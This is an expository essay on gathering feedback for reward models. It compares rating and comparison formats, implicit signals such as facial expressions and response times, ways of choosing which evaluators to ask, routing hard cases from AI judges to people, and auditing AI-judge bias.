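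A reward model that treats the six as independent will therefore be too confident. One remedy is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model by treating a ranking as three successive choices (the best of four, the best of the remaining three, and the better of the last two):

$$P(A \succ B \succ C \succ D) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \times \frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}$$

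If the four answers are equally good, this formula correctly gives each of the 24 possible orders a probability of 1/24. Multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the six pairs would give each order 1/64. However, the formula can't correct a misreading.

By the same calculation, a rating from 0 to 10 can provide even more information, up to 3 bits per minute, but it reaches that rate only if the evaluator would give the same number again.

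### Thumbs against a ten-point scale

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested how consistent people are in each format. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half marked each action as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the same 200 three-second clips, and the second hundred repeated the first. The researchers didn't tell participants about the repetition, and three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand hadn't noticed it.

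| Format | Same answer both times | Within 1 point | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | – | – |
| 0 to 10 | 25.2% | 58.2% | 77.7% |

The ratings were about as consistent as the good-or-bad judgements if differences of up to two points count as agreement. That margin can cover five of the eleven numbers, but ratings picked at random would still agree only 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random good-or-bad judgements. The rate of chance agreement would be higher for people who use only part of the scale.

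If random slips explained all the inconsistency in the good-or-bad group, each press would match the person's settled view about 86% of the time and provide about 0.42 bits of information instead of 1. But some people's standards also changed. Between the two halves, 74 of the 90 participants shifted their average judgement by more than about 5% of the scale, and 48 of them became more generous. The robot did the same things in both halves, so the change must have come from the participants.

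Participants who used the scale also differed more from each other. The typical person's pattern of ratings differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for good-or-bad judgements. Part of this gap may arise because a statistical test can detect small differences in standards more easily when people have eleven answers to choose from.

Participants spent an average of 29 minutes 56 seconds on the whole study with the scale, only 34 seconds longer than with the two buttons. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of feedback matched what TAMER and COACH are designed to learn.

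### Turning numbers into praise and blame

A learning algorithm such as TAMER has to treat a rating of 6 as either praise or criticism. Subtracting 5 from every rating works only for people who treat 5 as neutral. Yu and colleagues' method, STEADY, instead uses each person's ratings to infer which numbers mean good or bad.

STEADY labels a person's first 20 ratings good if they are above that person's average and bad otherwise. It then puts each new rating in whichever group makes the difference between the two groups' averages larger. Suppose someone has given ten good ratings that average 9 and ten bad ones that average 6, and then gives a 7. Adding the 7 to the good group would lower its average to 8.82, for a difference of 2.82. Adding it to the bad group would raise that average to 6.09, for a difference of 2.91. STEADY therefore counts the 7 as bad, although it is above the midpoint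 of the scale.

STEADY also weights the ratings. A rating counts for more if it lies beyond its group's average, away from the other group, and for less if it lies between the two averages. If a rating could plausibly belong to either group, the method swaps the most doubtful members of the two groups to separate the groups.

The researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's recorded feedback and ran every agent ten times on the real robot. Scores could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY scored on average 4.22 points more than agents trained on good-or-bad feedback, and 5.12 more than agents trained on ratings with 5 subtracted. Without STEADY, the ratings produced scores about 0.9 points lower than good-or-bad feedback did, so their extra detail helped only after STEADY had adjusted for how each person used the scale.

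The two kinds of feedback came from different people, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. The agents also learned from recordings of one partly trained robot, whereas a person who watched a robot improve might raise their standards. STEADY could then keep treating a 7 as praise for a while after the person stopped meaning it that way.

### Ratings against comparisons

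White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had the same people try both ratings and comparisons. Twenty participants each trained one of three simulated robots: a running cheetah, a swimmer, or a one-legged hopper that was supposed to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, with the order of the two tasks randomized. The clips lasted one to two seconds.

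In a questionnaire, participants described comparisons as more demanding, difficult and frustrating than ratings, and felt more successful when giving ratings. Yet they liked the two formats equally, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. Asking people which format they like may therefore be a poor way to find the one that tires them least.

Participants gave about 14 ratings per minute but only 8.7 comparisons. They still judged more clips by comparing, at 17.4 per minute, because each comparison covers two. For the cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar.

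Both formats allowed only two answers, so ratings could provide up to 14 bits per minute and comparisons up to 8.7. But ratings lose this advantage when nearly all of them are the same. If 90% of an untrained robot's clips are bad, each rating provides at most 0.47 bits, which reduces the maximum to 6.6 bits per minute. A comparison can still show which of two bad clips is less bad. White and colleagues also warn that unbalanced ratings can hurt reward learning, and that ratings don't distinguish between outputs in the same category. They suggest starting with ratings and refining the reward with comparisons later.

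Their reward model adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. It then sets boundaries between the categories so that each contains as many clips as the evaluator put there, which allows for people who are generous or strict overall. If $R$ is a clip's total and category $i$ runs from $R_i$ to $R_{i+1}$, the predicted chance of a rating in that category is proportional to

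$$\exp\left(-k(R-R_i)(R-R_{i+1})\right)$$

where $k$ sets how consistent the evaluator is. Suppose the boundaries between bad, average and good are 0.5 and 0.8, and $k$ is 30. A clip with a total of 0.6 then has an 88% chance of being rated average, 8% of bad and 4% of good.

The robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. For the cheetah and the swimmer, White and colleagues report a clearer advantage for ratings among the three best participants in each task. This evidence is weaker because the researchers picked those participants after seeing the results.

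### When richer answers help

One of the researchers also trained the cheetah using between two and eight rating categories. Three to seven categories worked better than two, although simple formats are popular partly because limiting people's options should make their answers less noisy. Performance dropped again at eight, perhaps because it is hard to remember what each category means. Each result averages only three runs with one expert.

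With simulated evaluators, more categories helped a walking robot, but a four-legged robot did better with two or three. The researchers suspect they set the boundaries between categories badly for the four-legged robot, so the right number may depend on whether the categories match real differences in the task.

Other formats let evaluators say what was good about an output, or when it became good. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, built software that collects five kinds of feedback:

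- comparisons of two clips
- separate comparisons for qualities such as speed and stride length
- ratings of single clips
- boxes around the important objects in an image
- the key moments in a clip, such as picking up a key and opening a door.

About 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics supplied judgements, but the large experiments used only comparisons. In a smaller test, people marked key moments in recordings of a robot in a maze, and a model learned to predict the next key moment as a subgoal. The robot scored 131.7 in a medium-sized maze and 150.6 in a large one, compared with 59.5 and 97.1 for the same learning algorithm without key moments. The test shows that marking key moments helped, but not whether spending the same time on comparisons would have helped more.

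In another test, people compared a simulated walker's speed, stride, leg preference, height and resemblance to a human. The trained policy could then adjust these qualities on request. A single overall choice couldn't support this, because it doesn't show whether someone preferred a walk for its speed or its posture. When five evaluators watched three clips with different settings for human resemblance, all five identified the most human-like clip and four identified the least human-like one.

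*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six feedback formats in ten simulated tasks, with programs in place of people. The programs gave ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrected versions of the robot's behaviour, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. The last two resemble a written remark like "tilting a full glass is bad", which applies to many situations at once.

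Comparisons had no special advantage. Judgements of groups of situations generally worked best, and their scores fell less when the researchers added errors. Demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Averaging the reward models from all six formats did as well as the best single format on the cheetah, but no better than the average format on a two-legged walker.

These results compare 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback, without accounting for how long a person would need to provide them. At the speeds that White and colleagues measured, 10,000 ratings would take about 12 hours and 10,000 comparisons about 19. Demonstrations would probably take much longer, and the simulated ones came from policies that could already do the task. Metz and colleagues also left out comparisons between nearly equal clips, which real evaluators find hardest. People might also struggle to score a group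 of situations, so the format that performed best in simulation could be the least practical.

### Reading the evaluator's face

A signal that people give anyway, such as a facial expression, would take no extra time. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* tested this with 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam and kept the data from 498. The visitors used key presses to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers asked some visitors to train the agent with facial expressions as well, and showed some a leaderboard with the scores of friends or relatives in the same room.

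Afterwards, the researchers trained a neural network to tell from two seconds of video whether the person had pressed the key for praise or for blame. They tested it on people whose videos were not used in training. Random guesses were right 50–51% of the time. The last column of the table shows how much an expression would reveal about the key press if praise and blame were equally common and the network mistook praise for blame as often as blame for praise.

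| Group | Accuracy | Information per expression |
|---|---|---|
| Key presses only | 66% | 0.08 bits |
| Asked to use facial expressions | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| Both | 78% | 0.24 bits |

About four expressions from the last group, or about 13 from the first, would therefore provide as much information as one key press. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be for someone who always grins when the agent fails, because the software would make the same error every time.

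The most accurate signal also took the most effort to give, because it came from people who had been asked to make faces and were competing with their families. The software also relied on key presses for timing. It analyzed only the moments around each press, when the person was certainly judging the agent. Without key presses, it would have to work out whether a smile was a reaction to Mario or to something else in the room.

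The researchers replayed the recorded games and replaced each key press with the network's guess, so no agent learned from faces live. In three of the four groups, the agents did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the fourth, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when every guess was right.

Even perfect guesses recorded only praise or blame, whereas the original feedback also reflected how many times people had pressed and when. Agents that learned from the full signal recovered from a slump in the middle of training, while agents that learned from praise or blame alone didn't. A network that predicted how strongly someone approved might therefore do better than one that predicted only praise or blame.

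### How long someone takes to choose

The time someone takes to choose is another signal that requires no extra effort from them, and it may show how strong their preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) bases this idea on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one. The stronger the preference, the faster the evidence builds up.

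Let $v$ be the average speed at which evidence builds up and $a$ the distance to either threshold. In the simplest version of the model, with the amount of noise fixed at 1, the chance of choosing the preferred option and the average decision time are

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of $2av$. The second adds information that choices alone barely provide when a preference is strong. The table sets $a$ to 1 and uses arbitrary time units.

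| Strength of preference ($v$) | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Telling the last two rows apart by choices alone would take many repeated comparisons, because nearly all the answers would be the same. Their decision times, however, differ by about a third. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines choices and times in a linear regression, which is fast enough for a system that learns while people use it. This method estimates preferences significantly better than using choices alone.

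The slow comparisons of similar cheetah clips fit this theory. But the students who labelled Setswana tweets spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the others, so a quick answer doesn't always mean that a question is easy. People comparing chatbot answers spend most of their time reading, so their preferences between long answers would look weak unless the software subtracted the reading time. The software would also mistake a bored evaluator's quick clicks, made without reading, for very strong preferences.

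*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers partial protection with a training penalty designed to keep small errors in the response-time model from biasing the reward. A bored evaluator's clicks probably cause errors too large for this penalty to handle, so developers would still need another way to detect careless answers.

### "No difference" and "cannot tell"

An evaluator who can't choose between two outputs may think they are equally good, or may not know which is better. Christiano and colleagues let evaluators give these as separate answers. Yuan and colleagues told workers to choose "equal" if the performance in both videos was similar, but also let them choose it if they couldn't decide. Their software counts both cases as a tie.

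Suppose 100 evaluators compare two answers to a medical question. Forty know enough to judge, and 36 of them choose the correct answer. The other 60 can't tell which answer is correct.

| What happens to the 60 | Votes for the correct answer | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| They choose "cannot tell" and the software drops them | 36 of 40 | 2.20 |
| They choose "equal" | 66 of 100 | 0.66 |
| They have to choose, and pick the more confident, wrong answer | 36 of 100 | −0.58 |

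If the 60 have to choose and guess at random, the result is about the same as when they answer "equal". The result in the last row is worse because their guesses all lean the same way, so the reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer. A "cannot tell" button prevents this only if people recognise that they don't know. It also gives tired evaluators an easy way to skip hard questions, so developers should check whether anyone uses it more as a session goes on.

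When an evaluator rates two outputs as equal, that doesn't show whether both were good or both were terrible. White and colleagues point out that rating each output separately would show this. Evaluators could also say how much better one output is. Yuan and colleagues suggest recording a slight preference as 0.75 of a vote for the preferred clip and 0.25 for the other, which needs no change to the training formula.

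### Small details of the screen

People may favour whichever answer appears on the left. Suppose they choose the left one 60% of the time when two answers are equally good. If they would otherwise prefer answer A 80% of the time, always putting A on the left would raise that to 86%. Randomising the order would bring it back to 79%, which removes nearly all of the bias. This leaves a little random error, which developers can remove by adding a term for the left-hand position to the reward model.

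Clip length affects what people can judge as well as how long they take. A two-second clip may end just as a robot starts to topple. Yuan and colleagues told workers to mark down a robot that was about to fall, even if it had travelled further than the other robot. Without that rule, some workers would probably have judged by distance and others by the likely fall.

Highlighting can save people from searching for what matters. In Yuan and colleagues' format for marking objects, software first draws a box around everything it recognises, and the evaluator only removes the irrelevant boxes. This is quicker than drawing boxes by hand, but anything a tired evaluator overlooks stays marked as important. Highlighting the differences between two chatbot answers could similarly lead evaluators to miss errors, because a changed sentence near the top can make an unmarked sentence further down wrong,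 and the highlighting would draw attention away from it.

Examples can help too. Yuan and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare clips of a car turning left at a junction, using three versions of the task. The first gave workers only a description of the task. The second added five comparisons that an expert had made and explained. In the third, the researchers also checked workers' answers against an expert's and discarded unreliable ones. Each addition significantly improved accuracy, and agreement with the expert reached 98% in the third version. That figure covers only the labels that passed the filter, so any estimate of information per minute should include the time spent on discarded work.

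## Choosing who answers: experts, ordinary evaluators and AI judges

An expert may charge $100 to compare two long pieces of work, while an AI judge may do it for a few cents. Developers who can afford only a little expert time must decide which comparisons to spend it on, and whether cheaper judgements are good enough for the rest.

Evaluators' skill also varies with the subject, so the best person to ask can change from one comparison to the next. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that RLHF algorithms usually ignore this and treat all answers as equally reliable.

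### Whom to ask

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) describe a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student. Each conference offers a different mix of application, benchmark and theory papers. The system sees which kind of paper the student gets, but not how relevant it is. Each day it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. On days when it asks a professor, the student reads nothing.

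The system is given each professor's price and reliability in advance. Reliability is λ from the extended Bradley–Terry model, where zero means guessing. It also assumes that the professors agree about what is relevant, so it treats any disagreement between them as error.

The simplest rule is to ask the most reliable evaluator every time, but this ignores the price. The method in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) asks the evaluator whose next answer is expected to reduce the system's error the most. It considers only the next answer, so it can miss the value of a series of questions.

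Freedman and colleagues' method, Active Teacher Selection, plans further ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. It keeps a probability for every possible set of relevance scores and paper mixes, simulates many sequences of recommendations and questions, and takes the step with the best average result after costs. In 20 versions of the task, it earned more than methods that explored at random for 50 to 200 steps and then stopped asking. It also did much better when it chose which professor to ask than when software picked one at random.

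The competing methods were at a disadvantage, though, because they always asked Professor 2, whose reliability was only 0.01. Even if one kind of paper were 7 points more relevant than another, this professor would choose it just 51.7% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that avoiding bad evaluators is worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence of how much the planning adds.

In another experiment, the "professors" were three ways of detecting COVID-19, from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test, and the system had to choose between vaccines. Active Teacher Selection found the best vaccine with few tests. A method that chose vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward on average because it spent nothing on testing, but it never learned which vaccine was best.

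### When a less accurate evaluator is more informative

Suppose benchmark papers score 5 for relevance, theory papers score 1, and application papers score either 6 or 8. One conference offers 80% application and 20% theory papers, and another offers 20% application and 80% benchmark papers. If application papers score 8, the first conference is better, with an average of 6.6 against 5.6. If they score 6, the second is better, with 5.2 against 5.0. The system therefore needs information on how much better application papers are than benchmark papers.

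| Evaluator's reliability (λ) | Chooses application papers if they are 1 point better | If they are 3 points better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 50.7% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

The most reliable evaluator chooses application papers every time in both cases, so even a thousand answers wouldn't reveal the size of the gap. The middle evaluator chooses them about 15 times out of 20 in one case and 19 times in the other, a difference usually large enough to tell the cases apart.

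Freedman and colleagues use this argument to explain why the system might ask Professor 2 instead of Professor 3, whose reliability is 50. But Professor 2 is too erratic for the argument to work well here. It would take about 40,000 answers for the sampling error to fall to half the difference between 50.2% and 50.7%, and the task lasts only 1,000 steps.

The argument also requires mistakes to become rarer as the gap grows. If someone presses the wrong button 10% of the time however large the gap is, their mistakes reveal nothing about its size. If the format allowed it, the system could just ask the most reliable evaluator how much better application papers are.

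### Choosing the question and the evaluator together

Since the best evaluator depends on the size of the gap, it makes sense to choose the question and the evaluator together. Liu and colleagues describe this as a search over every combination of comparison and evaluator for the most informative one. If the only unknown is the size of one reward gap, the information from an answer is

$$\lambda^2\, p\,(1-p)$$

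where $p$ is the chance that this evaluator chooses the better output. A higher number means that the answer helps to measure the gap more precisely.

| Reward gap | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |

The formula gives its highest value for an evaluator who would get the comparison right about 92% of the time, so close comparisons should go to experts and lopsided ones to ordinary evaluators. But if the evaluator with a λ of 8 charges ten times as much as the one with a λ of 2, the two provide about the same information per dollar on the closest pair. If the goal is only to learn which option is better, not by how much, greater reliability always helps, and price is the only reason to ask a less reliable evaluator.

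Real comparisons involve many qualities at once. Liu and colleagues describe dual active learning, which adds up the information from all the answers so far and picks the conversation and evaluator that would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. This avoids repeated questions about the same quality.

All these methods depend on accurate reliability scores. Freedman and colleagues tested a way of estimating these scores on two simulated evaluators. On a scale where the better evaluator scored 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, so a typical error was about 0.25. They also warn that the scores could reflect seniority, education or cultural background, in which case the system might rarely ask people from some groups.

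### Sending the hard cases to people

An AI judge can be one of the evaluators too. In a common arrangement called routing, the judge answers most comparisons and software sends the rest to people.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, of which 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are hard. A human answer costs 1 and an AI answer costs 0.01. The AI judge is wrong on 5% of the easy comparisons and 40% of the hard ones, while people are wrong on 25% of the hard ones. The table also includes two options that cost more than a single human answer: a majority vote of three people, and an expert who charges 5 and is wrong 10% of the time.

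| Who answers the hard 10% | Total cost | Errors | Extra cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 100 | 850 (8.5%) | – |
| One person | 1,090 | 700 (7.0%) | 6.6 |
| Three people | 3,090 | 606 (6.1%) | 12.3 |
| One expert | 5,090 | 550 (5.5%) | 16.6 |

Sending each hard case to one person makes the labels almost eleven times as expensive but lowers the error rate by only 1.5 points, because people find these cases hard too. The extra expense is worthwhile where people are clearly more accurate than the AI judge. If they were wrong on only 5% of the hard cases, the overall error rate would fall to 5%, but if they were wrong on 40%, like the judge, it would not fall at all.

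The value of a correct label also depends on why the case is hard. It is small if the two answers are almost equally good, but could be far above average if one of them contains a dangerous error that takes an hour to find.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a commercial routing system for labelling in online retail. For each case, software estimates whether a model's direct answer is good enough, whether the model should reason first, or whether a person should review it. The paper acknowledges that it treats human review as correct, although people can disagree, especially about subjective rules.

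### How RLTHF finds hard cases

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the AI judge's likely mistakes:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those choices. Software then ranks the pairs by how strongly the trained model agrees with the choice that GPT-4o made.
3. Pairs near the top are usually correct. Near the bottom, the model either found no clear reason for GPT-4o's choice or learned something from other pairs that contradicts it. Software reverses the choices that the model contradicts most strongly, and people label the pairs next to them.
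4. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the more trustworthy AI labels. Each human label counts four times, so that the far more numerous AI labels don't drown it out. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

To save more effort, the researchers ran this process on a quarter of the data and used the final reward model to label all of it. They tested it on the chatbot comparisons in HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts. People labelled roughly 9,700 comparisons (6%) in the first dataset and roughly 6,500 (7%) in the second.

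The first two rows of the table show agreement with the reference labels. The other rows show how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred a DPO-trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Measure | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4o | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy of the reward model after RLTHF | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
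| Win rate, RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, all reference labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Adding human labels wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers started with GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy on the chat data from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the extra weight on human labels and the removal of doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8% with the same amount of human labelling, compared with 75.7% with no human labels.

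However, Xu and colleagues changed some of the human choices before using them as reference labels. They trained a reward model on all the original choices and reversed the ones that differed from its predictions, which were 25% of the chat labels and 20% of the summary labels. They then used the resulting labels both as the human answers during the process and as the standard for accuracy.

This probably corrected many mistakes, since DPO on the altered chat labels produced a win rate of 55.7%, compared with 51.0% for the original labels. But it also made the labels easier for another reward model to predict. The experiment treated people's answers as correct by definition, whereas people in the invented example were wrong on a quarter of the hard cases. The researchers also needed every human label in the dataset to prepare the test, so the test doesn't show that 6% would be enough for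 a developer who starts with none.

### Biases of AI judges

AI judges have biases of their own. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that they can favour the answer they see first, longer answers, and answers from models like themselves (cited in Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*).

The order bias is the easiest to deal with. Developers can show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if its choice changes. In the invented example, this would add 90 to the cost of the easy comparisons, far less than the 1,000 that human answers would cost.

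The other two biases are harder to remove, because a longer answer, or one in the judge's own style, may really be better. Xu and colleagues used Claude to evaluate models trained on GPT-4o's labels, so that the judge and the labeller came from different model families. They also told Claude to favour concise answers. That instruction reduces the risk of a bias towards long answers but could create a bias towards short ones.

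AI judges can also inherit people's mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives them nearly the same guideline as human evaluators, along with up to eight labelled comparisons from a trusted set. The guideline and examples should help the judges apply the developer's standards, but any mistakes in them will also affect the judges' labels.

An AI judge can make an inherited bias worse. If 60% of evaluators prefer a wrong answer, a judge that always predicts the majority's choice will pick it every time. The reward gap then has no upper limit, whereas it would settle at 0.41 if the reward were trained on the evaluators' own choices.

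### Mistakes the router never sends

A router that sends people only the cases where the AI judge is uncertain will miss the mistakes the judge makes with confidence. In the invented example, 450 of the 700 remaining errors are in the easy comparisons, which no person sees.

Other models can help find them. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, build on *Hybrid Preferences*, a 2025 paper in which Miranda and colleagues study how to divide comparisons between people and AI. Ding and colleagues have a small language model predict each user's choices from a profile, and three larger models make their own predictions. They then estimate the small model's squared error:

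$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

Here $p$ is the small model's estimate of the chance that the user prefers answer A, and $\mu$ is the average of the larger models' estimates. If $p$ is 0.9 and $\mu$ is 0.3, the score is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9², or 0.57. If $p$ is 0.5, the score is 0.25 for any $\mu$. The method therefore sends the confident prediction to a person first, while a router based on the small model's uncertainty would send the 50% prediction first.

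The method also gives priority to people whose preferences the small model predicts badly. In the researchers' main setting, a question to someone whose labels have an accuracy score of 0.8 counts 56% more than an equally useful question to someone with a score of 0.9. Developers can also give extra weight to a chosen group. When the researchers doubled the weight of a random 10% of users, without giving priority to badly predicted ones, that group received over a third of the questions. Its accuracy score rose by 9 to 10 points, but the average for all users fell.

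With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, DPO achieved 75–86% of the improvement it achieved with true labels for all of them. Routing by the small model's uncertainty achieved 40–49%. The absolute differences were small, since the full improvement seems to have been only one or two points on a 100-point scale. The users and their preferences were also synthetic. In a test with 13 people, answers from the model trained on all the true labels were ranked first more often than answers from the model trained with this method (38% against 27%), though their average ranks were about the same.

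Adding models doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. In *CropReward* (2026), five models compare two ways of cropping a photo, and how much they agree determines how many people judge the pair. The people don't see the models' votes, and their own majority decides the final label. This is expensive for a dataset of 106,995 pairs, but a mistake shared by all five models can become a label only if most of the people judging that pair make it too.

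### Checking a judge against a human sample

A cheaper safeguard is an audit, in which people also label a random sample of the easy cases. Xu and colleagues' system did a version of this before relying on GPT-4o's labels. It asked people to judge less than 0.1% of the data, taken from the pairs where GPT-4o seemed most reliable, which is at most about 160 comparisons for the chat dataset. If people found no mistakes in 160, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate among such pairs was below about 2%.

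Small audits are much less precise when people and the judge often disagree. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people made 96 comparisons to check an automatic score for answer quality, and called 39 of them ties. The score matched their choice in 41 of the other 57, or 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 82%. Narrowing that interval to 3 points either way would take about 860 untied comparisons, or 1,450 in total if ties remained as common. At the prices in the invented example, that audit would cost more than all the labels.

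Developers can also use the human sample to correct the training penalty. Xia and colleagues have the AI judge label everything, including the comparisons that people have labelled, and calculate

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI, all}} - \left(L_{\text{AI, sample}} - L_{\text{human, sample}}\right)$$

where each $L$ is the average DPO penalty with the labels and comparisons shown. The part in brackets estimates how far the AI labels distort the penalty. For example, suppose the judge chooses the longer answer 70% of the time, but people choose it 58% of the time in a sample where the judge chose it 70%. The correction removes the 12-point difference without having to identify which of the judge's choices were wrong.

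How much the AI labels help depends on how often the judge agrees with people. If the sample contains 500 comparisons and the two disagree on 20% of them, the corrected estimate of 58% has a typical error of 2.0 points. The typical error would be 2.2 points with the 500 human answers alone, so thousands of AI labels have added very little. If the two disagree on only 12%, always because the judge chose the longer answer, the typical error falls to 1.5 points. Xia and colleagues' theory similarly implies that the number of human labels needed for the correction rises in proportion to the disagreement rate.

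The researchers tested the correction on a language model that continues film reviews in a positive tone. To imitate a poor AI judge, they flipped 40% of the correct labels at random, then gave the method the correct labels for 20% of the data. Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels beat the starting model 83.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for corrected DPO and 96.1% for DPO on all the correct labels. However, GPT-4o mini supplied the "human" labels. Because the flips were random, the experiment shows that the method copes with many random errors, but not whether it removes a bias towards long answers.

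People can also give the right answer themselves instead of comparing the AI's answers. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns how to divide a fixed budget between these two kinds of work.

An audit can't reveal a bias that the people in the sample share with the judge. Finding such a bias requires experts with enough time, or questions with known answers.

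### The case for AI judges

AI judges have practical advantages over people. They don't get tired, and they can relabel the whole dataset if developers change a guideline. A biased AI judge also tends to repeat the same errors, which makes them easier to measure and correct than the varied errors of a hundred human evaluators.

AI judges also perform well on some tasks. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students checked whether models' answers matched known correct ones. Their majority verdicts agreed strongly with an AI judge's, even when the wording of the questions varied. Each student made about 3,600 judgements in six hours, or one every six seconds, so most cases were probably easy. The result is good evidence that an AI judge can check an answer against a known solution, but weak evidence that it can choose between two pieces of advice.

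For less clear-cut questions, a fair standard for AI judges is how often people agree with each other. Freedman and colleagues cite three RLHF projects in which evaluators and researchers disagreed 23–37% of the time. GPT-4o disagreed with Xu and colleagues' reference labels 21–25% of the time, which is about as good or slightly better, although some human errors had already been removed from those labels. The AI judge that Melikidze and colleagues used disagreed with people on 37% of comparisons, matching the highest of the human rates.

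Human labels also helped much more with chat than with summaries, the two tasks Xu and colleagues tested. For chat, labelling everything with GPT-4o produced a win rate 6.5 points below that of the reference labels. For summaries, the gap was only 1 point.

GPT-4o is an old model, and current judges probably make fewer mistakes. That doesn't necessarily reduce the need for people, because the remaining mistakes may be the hardest to notice. A developer who changes the judge should therefore run a new audit before deciding how many comparisons to send to people.
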